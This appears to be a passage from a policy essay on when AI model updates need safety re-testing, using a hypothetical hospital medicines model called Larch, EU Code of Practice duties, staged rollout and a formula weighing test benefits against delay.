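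Lowering a model's numerical precision is the change most likely to go unnoticed. *Silent Updates* classes it as a change to the model itself, so it isn't on the list of component changes that trigger a new test, and the model's public name stays the same. But Kübler and colleagues found that compression can make a model less accurate. Adding numerical precision to the list would close this gap with almost no extra work.

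Most of these re-tests are for the hospital's benefit, and the laws may not require them even if the developer judges correctly. The European Commission's Code lists four risks that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A wrong dose for one patient isn't a systemic risk in this sense, and SB 53 also covers catastrophes. The hospital will usually have to write its medicines tests into the contract or run them itself.

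The answers would also be different if the hospital made the changes. It could write the new prompt and connect the booking system without telling the developer, though the developer would still be the one with duties under the Code. The Code asks developers to monitor how people use their models, but a developer is unlikely to notice one hospital's prompt.

Six small re-tests, one for each change, can miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined. For example, the new prompt may be harmless with the old filter but dangerous with the weaker one. Six changes that can each be on or off give 64 combinations. The hospital needn't test them all, but it should run its main safety test on the combination its patients will use.

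### The cost of waiting

Most published figures on the resources needed for re-testing are for time. Under the European Commission's Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, about the same as the month Anthropic once allowed. Computing costs can be small. For example, AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average.

A delay can itself cause harm if the update fixes something. Let p be the chance that the update makes the model worse, q the chance that the test would reveal it, m the number of extra dangerous answers a bad update would cause each week, and T the number of weeks before monitoring would catch it. Let g be the number of dangerous answers that the update is meant to prevent each week, and D the delay in weeks. The test prevents more dangerous answers than the delay allows if:

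p · q · m · T > g · D

Suppose an update to Larch has a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 extra dangerous answers a week, and a test would catch this 80 per cent of the time. Without the test, the pharmacists would need two weeks to find and fix the problem, so testing prevents 16 dangerous answers on average. If the update would also prevent 10 dangerous answers a week, a one-week test is worth the delay. A four-week test isn't, because delaying the update that long allows 40 dangerous answers, and even a perfect test would prevent only 20 on average.

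Two of these quantities, p and T, are very uncertain. The one-week test is worthwhile only if p is above about 6 per cent. The agent study could only narrow the share of new models that become clearly worse to between about 3 and 60 per cent, and it compared new generations rather than minor updates. T varies even more, from days for OpenAI's GPT-4o update to about 11 months for Anthropic's disabled classifiers. If a bad update to Larch went unnoticed for 11 months, the four-week test would prevent nearly 400 dangerous answers and easily justify the wait.

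The calculation also treats all dangerous answers as equally bad, which is unreasonable for weapons. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even a small p can justify a month's delay.

For less severe risks, the hospital could shorten the delay by running a one-day test and then giving the update to 5 per cent of its patients while longer tests continue. A bad update would then cause about 5 extra dangerous answers a week instead of 100. The EU Code recognises gradual release as a safeguard, but a developer can't use it to postpone a required assessment, because a change released to even a few patients is already on the market. An urgent filter that only makes Larch stricter wouldn't normally undermine the case for acceptable risk, so the Code would let the developer switch it on at once.
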